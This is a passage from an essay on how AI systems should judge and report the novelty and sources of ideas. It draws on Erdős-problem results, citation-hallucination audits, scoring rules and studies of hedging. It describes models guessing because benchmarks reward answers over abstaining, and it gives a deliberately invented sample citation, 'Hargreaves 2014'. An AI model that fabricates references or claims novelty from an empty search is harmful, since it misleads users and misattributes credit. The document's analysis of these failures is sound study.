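Another reason to treat 31% as optimistic is that the nine known solutions are only the ones that people or Aletheia found. If their searches together catch 80% of earlier work, about 11 of the 13 solutions were probably already known (9 / 0.8 ≈ 11), including about two of the four that still seem new.

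A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find half of all earlier work would together find three quarters. But two searches of the same database with similar queries tend to miss the same things. Ten more queries to a journal index would not have found the Chinese contest problem. Similarly, Bloom's "open" label meant that at least one search had already failed to find a solution to each problem in DeepMind's study, so repeating that search would add very little.

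### Why "I found nothing" must not become "this is new"

At 31%, nearly one in three announcements of a new solution would be wrong. Poor searching makes this worse, which is easy to overlook because it also produces more apparent discoveries. If DeepMind's team had stopped checking early, it could have announced nine new solutions instead of four. Someone who had not searched at all could have announced all 13. A person who wants a result to be new also has less reason to keep searching.

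A reader who hears only "This is new" cannot know whether someone spent an hour in one database or specialists worked for a month, whereas "I found nothing" at least leads the reader to ask where someone looked. Evidence was lost in much the same way in October 2025, when a question was labelled an "open problem" after a mathematician's unsuccessful search, and its answer was then reported as a discovery by GPT-5.

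Lean, the language Aristotle writes its proofs in, can verify by computer that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't show whether the theorem is new.

Sometimes a thorough search is hardly necessary. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in November 2026, nobody needed to spend weeks checking for an earlier proof, because specialists had wanted one since 1859 and would have noticed it. The Erdős problems that AI systems solved first had mostly received far less attention. Feng and colleagues think they had remained open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved nearly all of them easily. For a result like that, p is high because an earlier solver may not have thought it worth publishing. Even a new proof of a famous theorem may use somebody's earlier method, so its authors still need to search for prior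 work on its parts.

### Everyday ideas

The rates from the Erdős problems do not apply to the Sunday argument. A mathematician had already looked for solutions to those problems and found none, and experts had checked the answers in detail. Nobody has filtered the letter-writer's argument in this way. It is only two sentences long, and people have been writing to councils about opening hours for as long as there have been public libraries. A prior of 95% that someone has made the argument before seems more reasonable than 69%, although it is only a guess.

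The search is also likely to be worse. Most letters, leaflets and speeches at council meetings were never put online, and no index lists arguments the way some list theorems. If the chatbot's search has a 20% chance of finding an earlier version when one exists, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 95% to 94%. An empty search is then almost no evidence that the argument is new, although searching may still turn up someone to credit.

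The same steps apply, with different places to look. The chatbot could restate the argument using phrases like "access for working families" or "weekend provision". It could also search debates about swimming pools or post offices for the general point that cutting a weekend service hurts people who work all week. If it finds a match there, only the application to libraries might be new.

It is also less clear what counts as the same idea. Two mathematicians can agree on whether one theorem implies another, but the letter-writer and a columnist might disagree about whether "half of their days" and "unfair to commuters" are one argument or two. Without an agreed answer, p and s have no exact values. Reporting a 94% chance would therefore be too precise, but a model can still say that somebody has very probably made the point before.

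Public code repositories are easy to search, and a programmer can test whether two functions do the same thing. But searching for a function's name will miss versions with other names, so it is better to search for what the function computes and for the name of the underlying method. Much code is private, so even a perfect search of public repositories would miss some of it. It is sensible to assume that someone has already written any short, conventional function.

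### Automated novelty checks

Several groups are trying to automate this kind of search. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes AViD Journal, a program that takes a mathematics paper and gives a verdict on whether its theorems are new. For each theorem it works roughly as follows:

1. A language model translates the statement into Lean.
2. The program runs six standard automatic proof methods. If one of them proves the statement, the verdict is that the theorem is trivial.
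3. It searches Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.
4. If it finds nothing there, it searches two indexes of published theorems, TheoremSearch with 9.2 million statements and Matlas with 8.07 million. It discards papers that are later than the one under test.
5. A language model compares each remaining candidate with the theorem and judges it equivalent, more general, more specific or different.
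6. If there are no candidates, or all of them are different, the verdict is "statement novelty".

The last step turns "I found nothing" into "this is new", which is the inference that the program most needs to avoid.

Porto tested the program on papers that had been withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because somebody else already had the result. These make good test cases because the authors themselves admit the duplication, but only 12 of the 26 usable papers identified the earlier work. In a closer study of five withdrawn papers and five ordinary ones for comparison, the program produced Lean translations for seven. Porto checked these by hand and found that the four from withdrawn papers were faithful but the three from ordinary papers were all defective, so the test could not show how often the program wrongly classifies a new theorem as old.

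Such mistakes seem likely in the Mathlib step because the search tool gives no similarity scores, so the program accepts almost any result as a match. It matched all 18 of the classic theorems that reached this step, but it might have found a match for a new theorem just as readily. The formula above assumes no false matches, so it does not apply to a program like this until someone checks each match.

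The translations can also fail without warning. In Porto's first run, all five Lean files were empty, and Lean accepted them because an empty file contains no errors. In a later run, the model defined a "congruent number" as "true", which Lean also accepts. Testing such a file for triviality doesn't show whether the theorem in the paper is trivial.

Gaps in the indexes are the hardest limit to remove. Porto found that the earlier work behind a duplicated result tends to come from before the age of preprints, and the available indexes have gaps there. If an index contains 60% of the relevant earlier work, even a program that recognised every match in it would miss the other 40%. At DeepMind's rate of nine already known results in 13, a theorem would still have a 47% chance of being known after that program found nothing. An index of published theorems would normally leave out the contest problem,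 the blog post and van Doorn's comment.

The PriorProof system tests whether a proof technique occurs in a dated collection of formal proofs. Jiang and colleagues likewise point out that a technique can be missing from the collection and still be well known. Outside mathematics, the software that wrote Gupta and Pruthi's research proposals also checked them for novelty, but it passed the ones that experts later traced to a single paper.

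Literature-search programs are more useful for finding earlier work than for showing that none exists. A person can check a reported match within minutes to see whether it contains the same theorem. If a program finds no match, it should list the indexes it searched and what they leave out, such as contest archives and blogs, so that the user can search those sources next.

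## Naming a source from memory without inventing one

If a search finds no earlier version of the Sunday argument, the letter-writer has nobody to credit. She might still ask the chatbot for a reference, because she thinks councillors will take her letter more seriously with one. Suppose it answers from memory: "Hargreaves, P. (2014). Who loses when libraries close on Sundays? *Journal of Library Access*, 12(3), 45–58." The reference looks complete, but the article doesn't exist. The chatbot made up the author, the title and the journal.

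The Hargreaves citation is fabricated, so a reader who looks up the article will find nothing and become suspicious. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets some details wrong, such as the year or a co-author, and it usually still leads to the right work. An unsupported citation identifies a real work correctly but credits it with something it doesn't contain, as when ChatGPT attributed an invented theorem to a real paper by Larry Guth. This kind is the hardest to catch because a reader has to read the source to find the error.

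### Why models guess

References follow strict patterns, so a model trained on millions of them can put a surname, a year, a title and a page range in the right order and make the title suit the subject. Naming the person who made a particular argument is much harder, because the name can't be worked out from the argument. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn, and birthdays, which do not.

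They prove that pretraining leads to errors about such facts even if the training text contains none. Take a set V of valid answers and a set E of plausible wrong ones. Draw half of a pile of statements from real text and the other half at random from E, then use the model to sort the pile. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers. If this sorts a fraction m of the pile incorrectly, the model's own answers will be wrong at a rate of at least

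2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards models for matching the frequencies in real text.

For example, a model might be asked for the birthday of someone about whom it has learned nothing. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorting rejects every date. This is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the right one, so m is one half. Nothing is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The model must therefore be wrong at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time, as you would expect from picking one of 365 dates at random.

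In the same idealised setting, the rate of wrong answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The training text may well link the columnist to the Sunday argument only once. Sources are not quite as arbitrary as birthdays, since the subject narrows down who might have written something, but that also makes wrong names more believable.

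Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable after pretraining. They blame the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of naming the right author averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of right-or-wrong grading.

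Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to the effect in rankings on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, but it still had a slightly higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search fails.

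This explains why models would guess, but not how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Users also add pressure when they ask for references, especially a fixed number of them.

### What models produce when asked for references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without web search for papers on about a hundred topics in four fields. Naser told them to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model that knew of only five could not do both.

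Naser compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three scholarly databases, scored each out of 100, mostly on how closely its title matched a real one, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. By that standard, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of these citations were probably not inventions. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up 75 citations from this range on the web, and it found that 71 were real. Another 31% looked like garbled versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. If citations that scored 65 or more count as real, the ten models' rates fall to between 9% and 24%. The headline figures therefore include fabricated citations, garbled ones, and some correct ones that the matching program missed.

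The errors fit the account of rare facts. Every model hallucinated more when asked for recent papers (74.1% overall) than for the most influential ones (55.0%). Both figures are higher than the study's average of 42%, perhaps because the average includes prompts in which the models chose from a list of real papers. The rate was almost twice as high in structural engineering as in AI and language technology, whose literature is much better represented online.

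In one of Naser's conditions, the prompts told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. This shows that models can obey that instruction, but it doesn't establish Naser's conclusion that requests for citations cause the fabrication, because the models might still volunteer references when nobody mentions citations. The citation counts are somewhat better evidence. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many citations as the others and had the lowest error rates, which suggests that they left out some papers they were unsure of.

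Naser left out very large models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and models specialised for reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a BibTeX entry, a format that stores a reference as separate fields such as journal, year and pages. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, while 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to a different work or version. Only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

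Each entry had about eight applicable fields. If errors were scattered at random, only about 23% of entries would have been error-free, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a model sometimes returned the record of the wrong paper, so the author, journal and identifier were all wrong. In other entries it got only one field wrong, such as the page number. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched almost every time.

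Models gave the correct author in 91.1% of entries and the correct DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, in 75.5%. But the main scoring checked only the first author, whose name was already in the prompt. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell to 79.6%. The study shows how well models complete a reference to a known paper, not how well they remember whose idea something was.

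### How many fabricated citations reach print

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up on Google Scholar.

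Some references always fail such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues count the excess over the earlier level as fabricated citations, which gives the following estimates for August 2025.

| Archive | Share of references fabricated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
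| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025. The method cannot show that any particular reference is fabricated, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the total. But the rate was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports their explanation. The method could also undercount, because they accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference that other authors had copied could pass as real.

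Checking by hand is slower but can identify individual cases. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match, and the researchers looked for the cited works themselves. They found apparently non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They also counted references that resemble a real paper but have at least two key details wrong, so some of these citations are corrupted rather than fabricated.

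Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared papers from four computing conferences before and after chatbots became common. They found no untraceable cited titles in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, in 13 of 353 papers. Some were reworded titles of real works. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, counted only references that contained demonstrably false information and whose works they could not find. At the main symposium on computing education, they found three such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

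The counts all rise, but they don't prove that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may have copied some from Google Scholar or other papers. The rise also doesn't mean that the models are getting worse, since more people are using them. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to fabricate a whole citation, although it consistently got authors and other details wrong.

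Fabricated citations also distribute credit unfairly, because a model guessing from memory tends to name prominent people, who need the credit least. The real researchers whom Zhao and colleagues could match to names in fabricated citations had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references.

### When to name a source

Suppose that naming the right source earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong source costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. A model that has confidence p in a name can expect

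p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the model should name the source only if p is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in the instructions for each test question, and developers could also use the scores as a reward in training.

With t = 0.75, naming a wrong source loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2; the 2026 version has 3.) If the chatbot is 90% confident that a certain columnist made the Sunday argument, naming her has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the chatbot should leave her out, even though she is probably the right person.

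The right value of t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a court filing, t = 0.9 might be sensible, which makes one wrong source as bad as nine right ones are good. The rule also gives "I don't know" no penalty, but leaving out somebody who deserves credit does harm too. If leaving her out loses one point and a wrong name still loses three, naming her breaks even at 50% confidence. A model can often reduce that harm by saying there may be a source it can't identify, which is safer than lowering t.

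A model can apply the rule only if its confidence is well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring to 4,326 SimpleQA questions and gave them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But at the equivalent of three-point and nine-point penalties, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. With a three-point penalty, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong. Newer models may do better, but stating a threshold in the prompt was evidently not enough for these four.

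### Saying less than a full reference

A model that isn't confident enough to name a source may still know something about it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for a date, instead of guessing September 30. They suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that meets the required level of confidence.

Suppose a student asks for the source of the idea that punishment is an evil which only its good effects can justify. The model might be 55% confident that the idea is in chapter 13 of Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, 85% confident that Bentham argued it somewhere, and 97% confident that it is a utilitarian argument. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, it should name Bentham and leave out the chapter. If it were only 60% sure of Bentham, it could still give the student somewhere to look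 by saying that the argument is utilitarian or, if it was sure enough, that it goes back to the eighteenth century.

Broadening a claim never makes it less likely to be true, but can make it too broad to be useful. "Philosophers have long argued" gives the student nothing to look up. "Studies show" is worse, because the model is claiming that evidence exists when it may not know of any. For the Sunday argument, the chatbot should not turn "somebody has very probably made this point before" into "library researchers have found".

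A model needs more confidence to give a full reference than to give a name, because every detail has to be right. If it is 95% sure of each of five details and the errors are independent, the reference has a 77% chance of being correct. So a model without search should often give the author and the approximate title and leave out the volume and page numbers.

### Asking again

Repeating a question is one way to find out how confident a model should be. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to references in 2023. Kalai and colleagues cite their work among several studies that detect errors by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. For example, the letter-writer could open a new conversation and ask who wrote "Who loses when libraries close on Sundays?" If the article were real and well known, the chatbot would probably name the same author each time. If it had made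 up the title, it would have to make up the author again, and might give a name other than Hargreaves.

Naser found that citations a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two. Titles that only one model cited were real 16.5% of the time, while those cited by three or more were real 95.6% of the time. But these figures don't measure whether the paper contains the idea. Models from the same company may also share mistakes, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave many more of the same titles than most pairs of models did.

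Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check in 2026. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and gave no final answer if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but the check also discarded some correct answers, which lowered their ordinary accuracy scores. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the check raised the scores.

Whether two matching answers are more reliable than one depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model names the right author 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of 60 wrong names, each with a 1% chance. Two answers will agree on the right name 16% of the time and on the same wrong name only 0.6% of the time, so a name that comes up twice is right about 96% of the time. But if the model names the same famous person whenever it is wrong, two answers will agree on that person 36% of the time. A name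 that comes up twice is then right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer.

Misattribution is a serious risk when a model has learned to connect an obscure librarian's argument with a famous writer who retold it.

### Looking the source up

Looking up the source can catch mistakes that a model repeats. It is also the best way to correct details, because a program can copy them from a publisher's record instead of having the model write them. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that does this and had models use its records to revise BibTeX entries they had already written. The share of entries without errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models rarely changed a correct field to a wrong one. Models introduced more new errors when they could call the tool while writing the entry than when they revised it afterward. The test probably overstates the tool's benefit somewhat,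 because the researchers also used the tool to compile many of the correct answers.

A failed lookup does not prove that a citation is fabricated. Of the papers in which Sakai and colleagues flagged just one reference, only about 5% contained a non-existent one. The other flags mostly came from scanning errors and imperfect matching. Databases also contain mistakes. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, and in 229 of them the printed reference was correct but the database had garbled it.

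A search can also appear to confirm a source that isn't real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, created only because papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues found the exact title of one otherwise untraceable citation on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. Someone had uploaded the document on the submission deadline of the paper that cited it, and its figures were empty.

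It is therefore safer to rely on a publisher's or library's record, then open the work and find the passage that supports the claim. Only finding the passage catches citations of real works that don't support the claim, which none of these audits counted. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than fabricated ones, and say reliable ways to detect them are still being developed.

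Sources outside research are often harder to look up. A blog post or a letter to a newspaper has no DOI, and a model is less likely to have learned its author's name, so in ordinary conversation it will seldom have good grounds for naming anyone obscure from memory. Code is easier in one respect, because a programmer can open the repository that a model names as the source of a function and see whether the function is there.

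### A correct citation can come after the idea

If the chatbot gives the letter-writer the Sunday argument and only then finds a newspaper column that makes it, its reference to the column is an after-the-fact citation. The citation can be correct in every detail without showing where the chatbot got the argument.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation also requires that the model retrieved the document and that the document affected what the model wrote. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves a page saying it is Berlin. If the model used the page, citing it is faithful. If the model answered from parametric memory and then looked for a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A careless match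 can even lead the model to cite a page that doesn't support the answer, such as one that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife.

In one experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the system had not used the cited source to write its answer. Systems that write an answer first and then search for sources always produce unfaithful citations. Systems that retrieve documents first and cite them while writing may use them, but are not guaranteed to.

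Researchers can test whether a document affected a model's answer by changing the document. When Afendulev and colleagues gave models a document that gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the answer "Tokyo" must have come from the document. When a document is true, researchers can remove it and ask again. If the answer changes, the document probably had an effect, but if it stays the same, the model may have ignored the document or used it while also having the fact in memory. The share of citations counted as unfaithful therefore depends partly on how an experiment treats facts the model already had.

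Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where documents are complicated and a user may rely on a citation without being able to judge it. Another danger is that a model looking for support tends to find it. If the chatbot has already said that Sunday is the library's busiest day, it may cite the one page that supports this and ignore two that give Saturday. The answer would then be misleading even though every citation was correct. A model that adds sources afterwards should therefore also search for evidence against its claim.

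## Wording a statement when the source is unknown

Often the chatbot will have no source it can safely name for the Sunday argument. A vague phrase such as "experts point out" is no substitute, but chatbots often use such phrases. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations. They found apparent appeals to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, and a web address in 1.33%. In a small check, about a third of these apparent appeals were false alarms, and the saved conversations may have lost some links. Even so, appeals to authority probably outnumbered links by at least ten to one.

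### What each wording claims

The wording a model can honestly use depends on what it has checked. The table lists some common choices, including "I came up with this" and saying nothing about the source.

| Wording | What the model needs first | What it asserts | What a reader may also infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This column makes the same argument", with a link | It has opened the column and found the passage | The column contains the argument | The model got the argument from the column |
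| "I think this is Bentham's argument, but I haven't checked" | Enough confidence to meet the threshold for naming a source | Bentham probably made the argument | Bentham made it first |
| "This is a known idea, but I can't name its origin" | Evidence that other people have stated it, such as an established name for it | An earlier version exists | Nobody in particular deserves credit |
| "I don't know whether this is new" | No good evidence either way | The model can't tell | There is a fair chance that it is new |
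| "I searched these places and found nothing" | A search that it really ran, with a record of where and for what | The search found no match | The idea is new |
| "I came up with this" | A way to rule out having learned the idea in training, which a model normally lacks | The idea began with the model | Nobody else deserves credit |
| No comment on origin | A setting where readers won't take silence as a claim | Nothing | In a chat, very little; in a paper, that the idea is the author's own or common knowledge |

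A true statement can mislead readers by what it implies. For example, if the chatbot says only that it doesn't know whether the Sunday argument is new, the letter-writer will think the question is open. It should add that somebody has very probably made the argument before, though it can't say who.

"This is a known idea" is a factual claim, and it can take credit from the user. A model might still fall back on it whenever it is unsure, because it sounds modest. Suppose the letter-writer had pointed out herself that retired people can visit on any day, and the chatbot had only worked out the fractions. Calling the argument well known without evidence would then credit her contribution to an imagined predecessor.

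If a search finds nothing, the chatbot could say: "I searched the web for arguments about Sunday library hours and found none that compares working and retired visitors. I couldn't search council minutes or printed letters." The second sentence makes readers less likely to take the first to mean that the argument is new.

A model that says "I came up with this" may also mean only that it didn't copy the idea from a document in the conversation. The model can often check that, so it should instead say, "This isn't in the article you pasted."

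### Four exchanges

A man asks a chatbot why his bread goes stale faster in the fridge. A good reply just answers him: "The starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, which makes the bread firm. It keeps better at room temperature or in the freezer." It would be worse to begin, "This explanation draws on the work of food scientists whom I am unable to credit," because the explanation is textbook chemistry and a note on its origin wouldn't change how he stores the bread.

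A doctoral student asks for a way to estimate how much to trust a model's answers, to include in a research proposal. A poor reply would be: "Here is a novel method, which I call Resonance Scoring. Ask the model the same question several times, judge how well each pair of answers agrees, and calculate a confidence score from a graph of the results." Lin, Trivedi and Sun published these steps in 2023, and an AI-written proposal examined by Gupta and Pruthi repeated them under a new name.

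A better reply would describe the steps in ordinary terms and add: "I think there is published work very close to this, but I can't name the paper from memory. I'll search for it before you build on the idea." It would also leave out the invented name, which makes the method look new and the earlier paper harder to find. If the search finds the paper, the model should put the reference beside the method in the proposal, so that the student copies both.

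Suppose a programmer asks for a function that picks 100 random lines from a file too big to fit in memory. A good reply would supply the function under the comment "Reservoir sampling, a standard algorithm. Not compared with public code." The name lets other programmers look up the method, and the comment stays with the function when somebody moves it to another file. The model should not say "I wrote this from scratch, so you don't need to worry about licences," because it has no grounds for that assurance. If the function were long and unusual, the model should also suggest searching public repositories before the programmer's company releases the product.

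When the letter-writer asks, "Did you invent this?", a good reply would be, "I wrote it in answer to your question, but I can't tell whether I worked it out or picked it up in training. Somebody has very probably made the same point before. I haven't looked for an earlier version, but I can if you'd like to credit someone." Replying "Yes, I thought of it for your letter" would be groundless. It would be equally groundless, and falsely humble, to reply, "No, I can't invent anything. I only repeat what people have written." Models do seem to reach some results independently, as Aletheia apparently did with Erdős problem 1089.

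### Why one disclaimer for everything is not enough

Attaching "My ideas may come from sources I can't identify" to every answer wouldn't help the student see that the research proposal needs a search, because the same sentence would appear under the advice about bread. This is so even though the sentence would usually be true. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make a similar point about doubts over facts, that hedging every answer equally gives no information about any particular one.

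The best evidence for fixed disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. They answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify it. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, the reminder improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, but didn't significantly raise the number of correct answers.

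Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, too few to get used to a warning, and the researchers caution that people may learn to ignore it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that a disclaimer's position had no significant effect. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy. The survey had only 52 respondents, so it is weak evidence.

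A note on an idea's origin is worth including when it could lead the user to look for a source, credit somebody or stop claiming that the idea is new. The bread question meets none of these conditions, and neither does the letter to the council until the letter-writer asks.

### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Most experiments on expressed doubt concern whether an answer is correct, so they are only indirect evidence about how to say where an idea came from. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some of them, half of the engine's answers, chosen at random, included a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the engine less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges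 such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The first person is also more accurate for statements about origin. "I don't know who first made this argument" describes only the model's own knowledge, while "It is unclear who first made this argument" suggests that historians have looked into the matter and disagree.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so differences of a few points mean little. But a student who reads "I'm not sure, maybe it's Bentham" will probably ignore the name, even if the model had good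 reason to suggest it.

Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence each of 560 answers expressed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese readers took strong expressions of certainty to mean less confidence than most of the other groups did, and Italian and Hindi readers took the weakest expressions to mean more. These differences are tentative because each language had seven to ten readers, but a translated "probably" may convey a different level of confidence than the original.

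Hedges are most useful on the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read the models' ordinary explanations would rate the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People did better when the wording matched the model's confidence, but the researchers showed this by selecting cases where the two happened to match, not by testing a system that chose its own words.

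Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A long account of why an idea probably comes from Bentham could therefore persuade a student more than it should, so one sentence of explanation is enough.

Hedging a correct answer can lead people to reject it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first placed hedges only on a system's wrong answers. People's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the correct answers it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences for this version were not statistically significant. In attribution, a misplaced hedge could lead a student to leave out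 someone the model had named correctly.

Marking exactly which part of an answer is doubtful does not necessarily lead readers to check it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marks on the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. When a model adds a note about an idea's origin, it should therefore state what remains to be checked.

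The model can't count on users to ask what supports an answer. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, only 28.7% of users' replies requested support for an answer or disputed it. Hedged answers drew slightly more of these replies than others did, but the hedging may not have caused the difference. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere without saying so.

### Whether a model's words match its confidence

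Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives an estimate of its confidence in its answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a score that compares this confidence with how certain the statement sounds. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Yona and colleagues report scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 for current models.

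A model might still use "perhaps" consistently, even if the word reflects a different level of confidence than it does when people use it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the sentences where it used a given hedge. They then used that average to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same set of questions and by 0.26 on a different set. A developer who has measured how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" in trivia answers therefore can't assume that the word reflects the same confidence when the model names an author.

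Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so a reader could infer little about its confidence from the hedge it chose.

"I think this is Bentham's" may be more reliable than "I'm 85% sure this is Bentham's", although the percentage looks more precise. In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that models' verbal hedges were better calibrated than the percentages they stated. The models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than either, but users don't see those.

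Some statements about an idea's origin don't depend on the model's confidence. The model can check the conversation to confirm "I haven't searched," and "I have no record of where I learned this" is true of almost anything it states from parametric memory. Stating these facts plainly is better than scattering "perhaps" and "arguably" through the answer, which would make a sound argument seem doubtful when only its source is unknown.

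### What users remember a week later

The letter-writer may reuse the Sunday argument long after the conversation, when she is no longer sure where she got it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember where their ideas came from. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants had to copy their ideas from a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. Participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half of the time.

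About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them or from working with the AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would be about memory.

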